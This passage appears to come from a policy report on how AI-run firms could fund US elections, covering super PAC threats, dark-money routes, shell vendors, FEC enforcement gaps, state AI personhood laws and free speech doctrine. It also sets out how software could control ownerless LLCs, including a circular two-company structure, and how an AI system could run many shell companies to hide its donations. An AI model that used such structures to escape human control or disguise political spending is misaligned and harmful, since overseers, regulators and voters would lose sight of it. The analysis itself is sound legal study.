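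Davis-Diver (2026) notes in *The Big Crypto Whiff* that the industry had repeatedly threatened to do to others what it had done to Brown in 2024. Jon Ossoff, a Democrat seeking re-election in closely divided Georgia, still voted no, as did Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, whom Fairshake had supported in 2024. Davis-Diver, a critic of the industry, concludes that senators may have realized that most of the threats were empty, because crypto groups usually back candidates who would win anyway.

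The vote is strong evidence that the threat had limits. The bill was far short of 60 votes, so a Democrat who feared an attack could have voted yes without making it pass. None did, which suggests that they worried more about their party or their voters than about Fairshake. Davis-Diver points to public anger over the Trump family's crypto businesses, which made a yes vote unusually risky for a Democrat. The same threat might have worked on a less controversial bill that didn't involve a president's fortune.

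The vote also exposed a weakness in the method. Slotkin and Gallego had won six-year terms in 2024, so Fairshake could not punish them at the polls until 2030. A few days after the vote, Fairshake announced a $30 million campaign against Brown, who was out of the Senate and had not voted on the bill. Tyler Winklevoss, a crypto billionaire, wrote that there was "a lesson" in the Democrats' unanimous opposition. But attacking someone who had no vote is a poor way to show senators that their votes have consequences, although it might have kept a likely opponent out of the Senate.

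Brown's victory should make the threat less frightening but may not end it. He was a famous former senator running in a favorable year, and most members of Congress could not count on either advantage. Even a member who expects to win may prefer to avoid a $64 million campaign. Accepting the industry's help now also carries a risk, because some progressive candidates in Democratic primaries successfully attacked opponents for their crypto ties.

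There is less evidence on AI. Leading the Future had no vote comparable to the one on the Clarity Act, and researchers cannot count any state legislators who quietly drop AI bills after reading about Bores. But Sledge noticed general-election candidates publicly competing to seem more supportive of AI safety and regulation, the opposite of what Leading the Future paid for.

Unpopularity would probably be a bigger problem for an AI-run firm than for the AI networks. Andrews could attack Graham over data centers, and a candidate whose largest supporter was a company run by software would be an easier target. The firm could hide its role to protect the candidates it helped, but that would weaken its threat. Fairshake avoids part of this problem by pooling money from several companies under a neutral name while making its aims well known. An AI-run firm that gave to such a group could benefit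 from the group's existing threat, but it would have to accept the group's choice of targets, and the group would be unlikely to prioritize a bill that mattered only to the firm.

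## Hidden donors and newly formed companies

An AI-run firm whose support might embarrass a candidate could keep its name out of the public record by giving money to another organization, which then gives to a super PAC. The super PAC must report who gave it money, but it generally doesn't have to find out where that donor got the money.

### How a donor's name disappears

A firm that wants to put $1 million into a Senate race without voters finding out can give the money to a social welfare nonprofit, which later donates to a super PAC. The super PAC names the nonprofit in its report to the FEC, but the public version of the nonprofit's annual IRS return omits its donors' names. Late in the 2026 midterms, a cluster of Democratic super PACs reported at least $26 million from a nonprofit that was weeks old, according to a New York Times story quoted in Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money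 Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026).

The firm could instead give through a new company it sets up. The super PAC would report the new company's name and address. Delaware, where many American companies register, publishes a company's formation date and the agent who accepts its legal papers, but not its owners. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the FEC about one such donor, Ardleigh Impact Corporation, which registered in Delaware in 2023 and gave more than $2.5 million to six political committees from February 2024 onward.

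A firm can keep its name hidden without forming a new organization if it belongs to a trade association that buys advertisements with its members' dues. In its report to the FEC, the association gives its own name, the candidate's name and the cost of the advertisements. It must also name anyone who gave it money for political purposes, but not a firm that only paid its dues.

| Route | Report to the FEC | Name voters see | Name they don't see |
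|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit gives to a super PAC | Super PAC's list of donors | The nonprofit | The nonprofit's donors |
| New company gives to a super PAC | Super PAC's list of donors | The new company | The company's owners |
| Trade association buys advertisements | Association's spending report | The association | Firms that paid dues |

A nonprofit can also advertise directly. Campaign Legal Center's *CLC Alleges Dark Money Group Illegally Concealed Donors* (2026) describes the group Conservatives Network, which appeared during Missouri's 2022 Republican Senate primary. It spent more than $600,000 on an advertisement supporting Eric Schmitt, did almost nothing else and then went dormant. Campaign Legal Center argues that the group should have registered as a political committee, which would have required it to name its donors. More than three years later, the source of the money was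 still unknown.

### The ban on giving in another's name

Federal law prohibits donors from contributing in someone else's name, and prohibits anyone from knowingly lending their name for this purpose or knowingly accepting such a contribution. The ban is easy to apply to an employer who reimburses employees for their contributions, but harder to apply to companies, which may lawfully give their own money to super PACs, because all of a company's money originally came from someone else.

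In 2011 a company called W Spann LLC gave $1 million to a super PAC supporting Mitt Romney about six weeks after the company was formed, then dissolved a few months later. One of Romney's former business colleagues then came forward as the source. In 2016 the FEC split three to three on this and several similar cases, so it took no action. The three commissioners who voted against pursuing the cases said that donors had not had fair warning, and that in future they would ask whether someone had deliberately passed money through a company to avoid the reporting rules.

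Under that test, an AI-run firm that earns money from customers can give some of it to a super PAC in its own name, even if nobody has heard of the firm. The firm breaks the law if it creates and funds a company with no business of its own to make the gift. The ban concerns whose money is given, so it makes no difference whether a person or an AI system chose the recipient.

Nonprofits can break the ban too. In 2017 the American Conservative Union and others agreed to pay $350,000 after about $1.7 million passed through the group to a super PAC. But it is much harder to accuse a donor who gives to a nonprofit without directing the money to a super PAC. CREW's *FEC should investigate Alaska nonprofit and super PAC's apparent straw donor scheme*, published in November 2026, concerns an obscure nonprofit that gave millions to a super PAC active in Alaska's Senate race. Outsiders can see that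 payment, but proving a violation may require evidence of private instructions from the original donors.

Prosecutors can get bank records and emails that watchdogs can't. Campaign Legal Center's *CLC Calls for Investigation of Shell Corporation Donation* drew attention in 2020 to a new Hawaii company that had given $150,000 to a super PAC supporting Senator Susan Collins of Maine. The money came from a defense contractor whose former chief executive, Martin Kao, pleaded guilty in 2022 to making illegal contributions.

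### Leading the Future's Delaware companies

In the best-known AI case of 2026, Leading the Future's two affiliated super PACs reported their donors but may have hidden which businesses they paid.

On May 5, 2026, the Campaign Legal Center (2026) filed a complaint with the FEC against the two super PACs, American Mission and Think Big. American Mission had directed 94 percent of its spending to a company called Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big had directed 97 percent to Lantern Production Consultants, for a combined total of more than $10.5 million. By late October, the super PACs had reported paying $17.4 million to Summit Ridge and $21.3 million to Lantern, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's reporting.

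Both companies registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, gave Nevada mail centers as their addresses, and had no website. The super PACs reported paying them for an unusually wide range of work, which in Lantern's case included polling, television advertising, direct mail and text messages. Lantern had no other known client, and Summit Ridge's only other known client was a Florida committee that Leading the Future also funded.

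The complaint relies on a rule that a political committee must name everyone it pays more than $200 in a year, with the date, amount and purpose of each payment. In 1983 the FEC allowed Walter Mondale's presidential campaign to report payments to its media firm without listing the firm's subcontractors. The firm was separate from the campaign, negotiated its contract at arm's length and expected to have other clients. The Campaign Legal Center argues that Summit Ridge and Lantern meet none of these conditions, and that the super PACs must therefore name the businesses that did the work.

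Earlier cases show why a campaign might want to hide a payment. In 1996 Louis "Woody" Jenkins, a Senate candidate in Louisiana, paid for automated phone calls through his media firm because the company making the calls had ties to the white supremacist David Duke. Michele Bachmann's 2012 presidential campaign passed money through a vendor to an Iowa state senator who supported her. The FEC settled both cases.

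A super PAC has another reason to hide its vendors, since sharing one with a candidate can lead to illegal coordination. Outsiders can't check for coordination through a shared vendor if they don't know which firms the super PAC hired.

There is strong circumstantial evidence that the two companies exist mainly to serve the network, but it is less certain that the arrangement is illegal. In 2022 three commissioners voted to dismiss a complaint that Donald Trump's 2020 campaign had sent hundreds of millions of dollars through two firms connected to it. They thought a committee had to name subcontractors only if the firm it paid was just passing the money along. Under that narrower reading, the arrangement might be legal if Summit Ridge and Lantern managed the advertising themselves, and only an investigation could establish whether they did.

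Leading the Future told Wired that its tactics were legal. The FEC had too few members to investigate the complaint. Campaign Legal Center's *Pop-Up Super PAC Illegally Concealed Political Ad Spending, CLC Alleges* (2026) makes the same accusation against a group outside AI, Lead Left PAC. The PAC was less than three weeks old and had spent over $2.4 million on Democratic primaries through two newly formed companies.

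The complaint against American Mission and Think Big also gives a third account of the disputed $50 million behind Leading the Future. It lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, plus another $50 million from their firm, Andreessen Horowitz. These and the smaller gifts add up to about $125 million, the amount the network said it had raised. If the complaint is right, companies supplied about 40 percent of the money, far more than if only the founders' personal gifts are counted.

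### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

Anthropic also used a nonprofit, but it announced its gifts. It gave Public First Action, a social welfare nonprofit, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) said in July that the group may not use either gift to help or oppose candidates at any level of government.

Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reports that many news outlets assumed the February gift would pay for election advertising. Anthropic disclosed the restriction on the gift only after Transformer asked whether it complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Until then, Public First looked like a well-funded rival to Leading the Future, which could have reassured a legislator even though Anthropic had never made the money available for elections.

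Money that a nonprofit can't spend on elections can still help its election work. Transformer notes that people usually read the tax rules as keeping politics below half of a nonprofit's spending. On that reading, a nonprofit that spends $20 million on public education could spend nearly $20 million from other donors on elections. Public First Action had donors besides Anthropic. Anthropic gave it $20 million, and the group said in June 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million in total, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

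It can also be hard to tell education from campaigning. One Public First Action advertisement said that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards. The ad may not count as political activity for tax purposes because it did not tell anyone how to vote. Federal contractors can't contribute to super PACs, but an AI-run firm that sells to the federal government might still pay for ads like this one.

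Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, and the gift appeared under his name. But the super PAC received it in May, and the FEC published the filing in mid-July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). By then, voters had chosen between Alex Bores and his opponents in the June primary. Some groups deliberately exploit such delays, as Petry explains in *Dark Money Strategies Evolve to Keep Funders Hidden* (2026).

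### A regulator without enough members

The FEC has six seats and needs at least four commissioners to open an investigation, penalize a violation or issue an advisory opinion. It lost that quorum in April 2025, after two Republican commissioners resigned and President Trump fired a Democrat, Ellen Weintraub. Another Republican left later that year, so the commission had only two members, both Democrats, during the 2026 midterms.

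Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, reports that the FEC had a backlog of more than 300 enforcement cases, about a third of them close to the five-year deadline for seeking civil penalties. The Senate planned a December 7, 2026 vote on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, and Republicans had enough seats to confirm them.

Their confirmation would give the FEC exactly four members, two from each party. Any action that needs four votes would then have to be unanimous, so a single commissioner could block an investigation. The FEC often deadlocked along party lines even when it had more members. It has also lost many experienced staff, and estimates that those who left in the 2026 fiscal year took about 229 years of institutional knowledge with them.

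The FEC kept publishing campaign reports throughout, and its staff still flagged missing information and excessive contributions. Honest donors therefore remained visible, while a group that hid its donors illegally had little to fear from the FEC. Such a group still risked punishment, because the Justice Department can prosecute deliberate violations, and a watchdog can go to court if the FEC fails to act on its complaint within 120 days.

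The lapse also kept the FEC from issuing any advisory opinions for 19 months. During that time, firms could not get official answers to new legal questions, such as whether an AI system can authorize a contribution on a company's behalf.

A full Commission would still have to work with the existing rules. In *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, a statement Issue One released before the Senate vote, Michael Beckel notes that wealthy interests can spend millions through groups that never name them. Issue One, which campaigns for political reform, wants Congress to make political advertisers disclose their donors before Election Day.

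### How much money is hidden

In the latest full estimate, Petry, writing for the Brennan Center, a policy institute that favors stronger disclosure, puts dark money in the 2024 federal races at $1.9 billion or more, nearly double the record set in 2020. The total covers nonprofits and shell companies that don't disclose their donors. It includes what these groups spend themselves, what they give to super PACs, and advertising they don't report to the FEC.

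The result depends on how researchers classify each group. The Wesleyan Media Project (2025), which tracks political advertising, works with the research group OpenSecrets to sort sponsors by how fully they disclose their donors. Some super PACs fall in the middle because they name all their donors, but a few of those donors are nonprofits that don't disclose their own.

The estimate probably omits some spending, because some online advertising leaves no public record. It may also include some money that isn't secret, since a few donors announce their gifts to nonprofits, as Anthropic did. The total is still so large that an AI-run firm's hidden gift of a few million dollars would not stand out.

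### What disclosure would reveal about an AI-run firm

Suppose an AI-run firm follows every rule and gives $5 million to a super PAC in its own name. The super PAC's treasurer would sign a report listing the firm's name and address, the date and the amount. If the firm bought the advertisements itself, someone would sign a report on its behalf and certify that it had not coordinated with a campaign. Neither report would show who chose the candidate, so an AI-run firm would look like any other company.

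In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Democracy, Discourse, and the Artificially Intelligent Corporation*, the law professor Michael Siebecker argues that companies could use AI to sway voters undetected because the law generally doesn't make them disclose political spending. His claim about disclosure is too broad, since the FEC requires reports from companies that buy election advertisements and from super PACs that take their money. His concern applies better to gifts to nonprofits and to the AI's role in the decision to spend, which no campaign report covers.

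Ownership records could have helped fill this gap. Under a law passed in 2021, most small companies had to tell the Treasury Department's financial crimes office, FinCEN, which individuals owned at least a quarter of the company or exercised substantial control over it. The law exempted companies with more than 20 full-time employees and over $5 million in revenue, but an AI-run firm with almost no staff would have had to report. In March 2025 FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States and kept the requirement only for foreign companies registered to do business there.

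A firm registered in Delaware therefore does not have to report its owners, although a later administration could reverse that rule. The original requirement would have been a limited check, because FinCEN did not open its database to the public and a person with formal control could have filed truthfully while an AI system made all the decisions. But a firm with no human in control would have struggled to complete the form honestly. Without that requirement, software can more easily control a company unnoticed, a possibility that the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki raised in 2018.

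For now, watchdogs mostly find hidden donors and vendors when the people behind them are careless, for example when they register two companies on the same day and use mail centers as addresses. An AI system could probably set up and run many companies more cheaply than people can, and make each look more like a real business. Doing this to disguise a contribution would still be illegal, but outsiders would have fewer clues.

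Secrecy is also more useful to a firm with political contacts. A chief executive who funds a nonprofit can privately tell a senator about the gift and get credit for it while voters remain unaware. An AI-run firm with no contacts in Congress would find this harder.

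## Companies controlled by software and their claim to free speech

Most newly formed donor companies have a person behind them who chose to stay hidden. American company law may also permit algorithmic entities, which have no person behind them. Company law determines whether such an entity can exist, hold money and sign contracts, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to stop it from spending that money on politics.

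### Two companies that own each other

An AI-run firm would most likely be a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, aren't personally liable for its debts. Members set the company's rules in a private contract called the operating agreement, and states let them put almost anything in it. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that this freedom is enough to let members put software in charge of the company.

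*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) restates the original method. A founder creates an LLC with an operating agreement that requires it to do whatever a particular software system decides. The founder then transfers the system's hardware and intellectual property to the company and withdraws, leaving it with no members.

Critics mostly object to the withdrawal, because LLC statutes often seem to assume that somebody is a member. A second method avoids this problem by using two companies:

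1. The founder creates two LLCs, A and B, and is at first the only member of each.
2. Each company adopts an operating agreement that leaves its decisions to software.
3. A admits B as a member, and B admits A.
4. The founder withdraws from both.

Each company now has the other as its member, and software controls both. In an ordinary corporation, shares held in this circular way carry no votes, because directors could otherwise use them to protect their own positions. LLC statutes usually have no such rule. Neither company would need to vote anyway, because the operating agreements already put the software in charge.

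Suppose company A earns $3 million a year by reselling computing power, and its software decides to give $500,000 to a super PAC. The only member with standing to complain is company B. The software would not have to be especially intelligent, but it would need a way to respond to lawsuits, because a company that ignores a suit loses by default. Bayern suggests that the founder could retain a lawyer from the start.

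The founder could also keep human members but make them powerless. In Bayern's most extreme example, an LLC has 1,000 members, chosen almost at random and paid a token sum to join, and 990 of them must agree to any change. Twenty members are then paid another small sum to promise to vote no, so no change can pass. More realistically, four people who want the software to stay in control could require their own unanimous consent before anyone interferes with it. Because those four could still change their minds together, their company would not quite be an algorithmic entity.

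### Whether courts would accept the arrangement

The lawyer Matthew Scherer doubts that any of this would survive in court. According to Bayern, Scherer argues that a company stops being an LLC once its last member leaves. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", and other states' statutes describe companies run by either members or managers. Scherer also notes that New York's statute calls a manager "him or her", which he takes as a sign that legislators expected humans to be in control.

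Bayern replies that definitions don't override a statute's operative provisions. New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and a later section describes when a company without members continues to exist. Virginia's statute expressly provides for LLCs that begin without members. The pronoun proves little, because companies have managed other companies in New York for decades.

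The reply about definitions is convincing, but it doesn't show that a company can go without members forever. New York's statute and the uniform act that many states have copied both set a default time limit for finding a new member. The two-company version is safer because each company always has a member. A judge might still conclude that nobody really owns either company. Bayern is confident that courts would not do so, but that is a prediction rather than a settled rule.

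Two practical points support the prediction. Courts rarely dissolve a working company, and they usually do so only when a member asks. The founder needs just one cooperative state, because other states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the state that registered it.

Bayern adds that founders could evade hostile courts. Operating agreements are private, so an outsider would first have to discover the arrangement, and a dishonest founder could name a false member or rewrite the agreement before a trial. This may be true, but it shows only that such a company could escape notice. A company that survived by lying about its members would struggle to claim a constitutional right in court.

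Ordinary corporations are harder to hand over to software than LLCs, which need no board. Delaware's corporation statute and the model act that many other states follow both require every director to be a human being. *Bots as Corporate Directors?* (Heminway, 2026) reviews Zhaoyi Li's argument that an AI agent could serve effectively in a similar decision-making role. Under the present rules, an AI system can advise a board that always follows its advice, but the directors keep the legal power to refuse.

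### Why such companies would be hard to find or forbid

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepts Bayern's legal analysis and finds it alarming. LoPucki argues that algorithms can already lawfully control most types of company in most countries, and that governments could do little about it. Most American states register companies without learning who controls them, so they can't tell which ones have no human controller. If a state found out and objected, the company could move its registration elsewhere. States also compete for registration business, which discourages them from imposing strict rules.

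Copying the algorithm makes enforcement even harder. *Human Indignity* (Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes LoPucki as noting that some jurisdictions will form a company in as little as an hour for as little as $70. If the same algorithm controls companies in three jurisdictions, a court order against one does not affect the other two.

LoPucki expects such companies to be most successful in crime, because nobody can imprison them. Campaign finance law has the same gap, because the federal ban on corporate contributions makes officers and directors liable if they consent to an illegal contribution, and an algorithmic entity might have no officers or directors. A court could still fine the company or seize its assets, and prosecutors could pursue a founder who had set it up to break the law.

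The argument about detection became stronger again in 2025, when the Treasury exempted American companies from having to report their owners. But the history of that requirement weakens LoPucki's claim that it is "virtually impossible for any government" to regulate these companies. A national rule would still apply to a company that moved to another state, and Congress has shown that it can pass such a rule, although keeping it in force has been harder.

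### State laws on AI personhood

By June 2026, at least nine state legislatures had passed or considered laws declaring that AI systems cannot be conscious, be legal persons or have moral status, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The table lists the main measures, a later proposal in Kentucky and a Delaware draft that takes the opposite position.

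| State | Stage | What the measure does or would do |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Denies personhood to AI, animals, natural features and objects |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | Denies AI legal personhood |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Stops government bodies from recognizing AI as a legal person |
| Tennessee | Passed the legislature; awaiting the governor's signature on April 26, 2026 | Excludes AI from the legal meaning of "human being" and "natural person" |
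| Oklahoma | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026; a committee then recommended it | Denies AI legal personhood |
| Ohio | Bill introduced | Denies AI legal personhood, and bars AI from managing companies or owning property |
| Kentucky | Proposed in September 2026 | Denies AI personhood, and stops people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability |
| Delaware | Draft, not yet introduced in November 2026 | Lets AI agents manage a new type of company |

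JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) follows the Tennessee and Oklahoma bills through their legislatures, and AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) describes Tennessee's definitions. Lawmakers in South Carolina, Washington and Missouri have also introduced bills.

Most of these measures would not stop Bayern's method, because it does not require a state to treat software as a person. The LLC is the legal person, and the software decides what it does. Idaho's law, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, expressly preserves the legal status of companies the state already recognized. An Idaho court would have to read the law broadly to find that it forbids an LLC from following an algorithm.

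The sponsors were mostly thinking about other problems. Cody Maynard, who introduced the Oklahoma bill, said AI should have no more rights than a hammer and mentioned people trying to marry AI companions, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood*. James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that Kentucky Representative Adrielle Camuel wants to keep people from blaming an AI system for their own crimes.

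The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* addresses the problem more directly because it would also bar AI systems from managing companies. But a firm could register in another state, or appoint a human manager who did whatever the software recommended. Brensing (2026) writes in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* that no jurisdiction has yet passed a law aimed specifically at the formation of algorithmic entities.

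Some states have moved in the opposite direction. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) notes that several had changed their company law to accommodate businesses that run entirely on computer code. These laws mainly concern companies that people govern through blockchain software, which carries out rules the members have agreed on. Delaware's draft would go further by giving the manager's role to an AI agent that makes its own decisions.

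### Delaware's proposal and the businesses AI already runs

The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. Each AIC would have one member, either a person or a Delaware company, and an AI agent as its manager. It would operate in a supervised trial for up to 24 months and could test its business only on other organizations, not individual customers.

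An AIC would be an AI-run firm but not an algorithmic entity. Before the trial begins, the applicant would have to swear that it can shut the AI agent down. The secretary of state could order the company to dissolve for acting outside its approved purpose or against the state's interests, and no court could review the final decision. The member would have to keep enough cash in the company. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* reports that the member would lose limited liability by leaving the company short of capital or using it for fraud or deliberate lawbreaking.

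Under the draft, the company's name would have to include "AIC" or the full phrase it stands for, so a super PAC's report of the company's gift would show that an AI system managed the donor, which today's reports do not. The draft also presumes that an AI agent intended its actions and their foreseeable consequences. This could help a Delaware court deal with an offense that depends on intent, but it would not change what federal prosecutors have to prove under campaign finance law.

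The draft allows the single member to be another LLC, which may be a loophole. If Bayern is right, that LLC could have no human owner. The application requires a human contact and disclosures about key personnel, which would make this difficult to hide. But the state would keep the application records confidential, so voters and journalists would depend on officials to notice.

Supporters argue that a recognized legal form makes AI easier to control. A commentary in Fortune (2026) says that it would create "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". The argument has some force, because the alternative may be an unsupervised company of the kind Bayern describes. But people who want to avoid supervision have no reason to choose the supervised form. According to the commentary, the AI company Norm Ai leads the partnership developing the plan, so some of the plan's supporters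 have a commercial interest in it.

Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, has backed the idea. When the billionaire Mark Cuban wrote that some state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent, Meyer replied "On it!", according to Spotlight Delaware. James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer on October 26 to request documents about the plan (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026). In November, Quinn found that nobody had introduced the bill (*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, 2026).

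Quinn also describes Andon Market, a small San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. An AI agent called Luna decides what to stock and what to charge, hires employees and writes the shop's blog. An AI system that can make a small company's everyday decisions could also choose a super PAC and approve a payment, but the experiment does not show that a company can do without human owners. Delaware's trial would probably exclude such a shop because its customers are individuals.

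People still have to set up such businesses. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, told the state's AI commission that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC because the rules contain "human touches", according to Government Technology. Bayern's method is compatible with this, since a human founder files the papers and then leaves.

### What the Constitution would have to protect

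A company that can own property doesn't automatically have a right to spend money on elections. LoPucki, citing *Citizens United*, lists that right among those of an algorithmic entity. Yampolskiy quotes a more cautious version, in which the rights would "perhaps even" include political spending. Bayern leaves constitutional rights out of his argument, treating them as a separate matter of interpretation.

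*Citizens United* allows corporations to spend independently of candidates, but they still may not give company money to federal candidates. Yampolskiy is therefore also wrong to write that the ruling permits "unrestricted donations from corporations to politicians". Such donations would make it especially easy for an AI-controlled company to turn wealth into power. An algorithmic entity would instead be claiming a right to buy its own advertisements or fund a super PAC, and would still have to find a way to influence politicians with that money.

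The FEC's rules are the same whether people or software control an American company, so an ownerless firm that met the filing and signing requirements could spend money on elections today. Its constitutional claim to free speech would matter only once Congress, a state or the FEC tried to stop it.

### The case for protecting an ownerless firm

The firm's best argument is that *Citizens United* protected political speech largely because of its value to voters, regardless of who paid for it. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in a concurrence that the First Amendment is "written in terms of 'speech,' not speakers." An advertisement about a senator's voting record contains the same information whether a family business or an algorithm bought it.

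In *SIRI-OUSLY 2.0* (2017), Massaro, Norton and Kaminski argued that free speech law might protect even the words of a machine that could truly think. They found a "surprising lack of humanness" at the law's core. Courts and scholars increasingly justify free speech by its benefits to listeners and by the danger of letting government choose who may speak, and neither reason requires a human speaker.

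Massaro and colleagues present this as a discovery about free speech law. They acknowledge that its consequences may seem dangerous, and suggest that courts could respond by paying closer attention to the harm speech does to human listeners. Their argument therefore shows how a court could protect an ownerless firm without departing from familiar principles, but it does not show that a court would have to.

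In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, Sunstein (2024) thinks that AI as such probably has no free speech rights, any more than a toaster does. But a law restricting AI speech may violate the rights of people who produce it or want to hear it. If Congress forbade AI systems to criticize the president, the law would be plainly unconstitutional because of its effect on human listeners.

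An ownerless firm can rely less on the rights of the people who made its system. Sunstein doubts that restricting a fully autonomous robot would violate its inventor's rights, because the inventor isn't the one speaking. He compares the inventor to Dr. Frankenstein, who would have little ground to object if the government silenced the monster. A founder who has withdrawn from an ownerless company is in much the same position.

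Listeners have a better claim. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the government refused a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom American professors had invited to speak. Mandel had no constitutional right to enter the country, but the Supreme Court recognized that the professors had a right to hear him. Voters might similarly claim a right to hear an ownerless firm's advertisements.

The people who run a super PAC also have free speech rights, and they could object that a ban on the firm's gifts to the group reduced what they could say. The D.C. Circuit lifted the limits on gifts to super PACs because it reasoned that independent spending cannot corrupt, and that reasoning does not depend on who controls the donor.

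### The case against

*Citizens United* also described companies as associations of citizens, and it relied on shareholders to keep their political spending in check. An ownerless firm is not an association of citizens and has no shareholders. Scalia's concurrence is limited in the same way, because the speakers it lists as protected are all individuals or groups of individuals.

The idea of an ownerless firm is older than *Citizens United*. Reyes retells a 1986 story by the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen about the Personless Corporation, a widget maker that buys back all its shares, dismisses its workers and leaves management to computers, while continuing to support political candidates who favor its business. Dan-Cohen thought the change would make little difference to its legal status. That is plausible for contracts and property, where the main requirement is that somebody pay debts and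 keep promises, but less so for political rights if companies have those rights only because their members do.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett stated this view of company rights in her concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws that limited how social media platforms remove posts. She wrote that corporations, which are composed of human beings with First Amendment rights, have those rights themselves, but that foreign companies located abroad do not. A company composed of no human beings would not fit her description of corporations.

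The argument about listeners is weaker in practice than it first appears. The professors in *Mandel* lost because the Court held that the government needed only a legitimate and genuine reason to refuse the visa. Judges give the government unusual freedom in immigration cases, so *Mandel* would not settle a dispute about campaign advertising. But it shows that the government can fairly easily override a right to hear someone when the speaker has no rights.

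The ban on foreign nationals buying American campaign advertisements is a closer comparison. It applies even if voters would find the advertisements useful. A federal court upheld the ban in *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), reasoning that the country may exclude foreign citizens from its democratic self-government, and the Supreme Court affirmed without an opinion. The government could argue that software is also outside the political community. The firm could answer that an American company is not foreign, but it would struggle to explain which members of the community it represented. The comparison also weakens the super PAC's argument, because super PACs may not accept foreign money either.

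Michael Siebecker makes the broadest case against protection. In *Chat GPT and Corporate Political Speech*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he imagines a gun company with falling sales that hires a consulting firm. The firm's AI system, Ethel, predicts that racism, distrust of the media and fear of government will sell more guns. Ethel studies individual consumers, then creates fake social media users who befriend them and change their political views without mentioning the company's products.

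Siebecker concludes that giving AI-controlled companies the same political speech rights as people "surrenders the political realm to algorithmic entities". He thinks AI control of companies is incompatible with *Citizens United*, and that courts should reconsider how far companies have constitutional rights at all.

Siebecker's example shows why unlimited corporate speech could become more dangerous, but the gun company in it isn't an ownerless firm. Its human managers hired the consultants, so it has a strong claim to free speech under the present rules. Much of the harm also comes from deception, which the government could address by requiring companies to identify themselves, as the Supreme Court allowed in *Citizens United*. Siebecker gives a reason to change the law for every company that uses AI in politics, but a judge who wanted to exclude only ownerless firms could do so without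 overturning *Citizens United*.

In his 2024 law review article *Democracy, Discourse, and the Artificially Intelligent Corporation*, Siebecker proposed the milder remedy of reinterpreting directors' legal duties so that companies would pay more attention to what shareholders and others affected by the business want. This could restrain a company whose directors rely on AI, but an ownerless LLC has no directors or shareholders.

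In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) also oppose legal personhood for AI, calling it unjustified and disastrous. Their recommendations include control by natural persons. Brensing would accept limited personhood, but only for companies inside a holding structure that people control, and is developing a trial with European companies. Neither proposal would allow a company that no human can overrule.

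### Firms with human owners

An AI-run firm with human owners has a much stronger claim to free speech than one without. Suppose three people own a software company and appoint an AI to run it, including its political budget. They are an association of citizens who have chosen how to manage their property, and they can replace the AI if they dislike its choices. A law that banned the company's advertisements because an AI had selected them would restrict the owners' speech. Sunstein thinks it is irrelevant that AI generated the text when a person uses it to produce a message, and the same reasoning should cover a company that uses AI to choose which candidate to support.

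In her concurrence, Barrett thought that a platform clearly exercises its own judgement if people decide which posts to remove and an algorithm carries out their decision. She was less sure about a platform whose owners tell an AI system to remove "hateful" content and let it decide what counts as hateful. In that case, a human being may not have made the expressive choice that the First Amendment protects.

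The equivalent in politics would be an owner who tells an AI system to "support candidates who are good for the company" and never looks at which ones it picks. On Barrett's reasoning, a court might ask whether anyone chose to support those candidates. But she wrote only for herself and left the question open. It can also be hard to tell whether a platform is communicating anything when it removes posts, whereas a campaign advertisement is plainly speech, so a court would have less need to look for a human choice behind it.

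Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she refused to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She wrote that the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", and she drew on the doubts Justice Barrett had raised in her concurrence in Moody v. NetChoice.

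The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the order. It has little weight as a precedent because it was a preliminary decision by one trial judge. It also concerned private conversations and a claim that a defective product had caused a death, which is very different from a company paying for an advertisement. Still, it shows that a court may accept the rights of listeners in principle but decline to protect what an AI system produces.

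A firm's human owners could easily deal with most of this uncertainty by adopting a short written policy on which issues to support, reviewing the AI's proposed spending and occasionally rejecting some of it. They would then have made the expressive choices that Barrett was looking for, which an ownerless firm has nobody to make.

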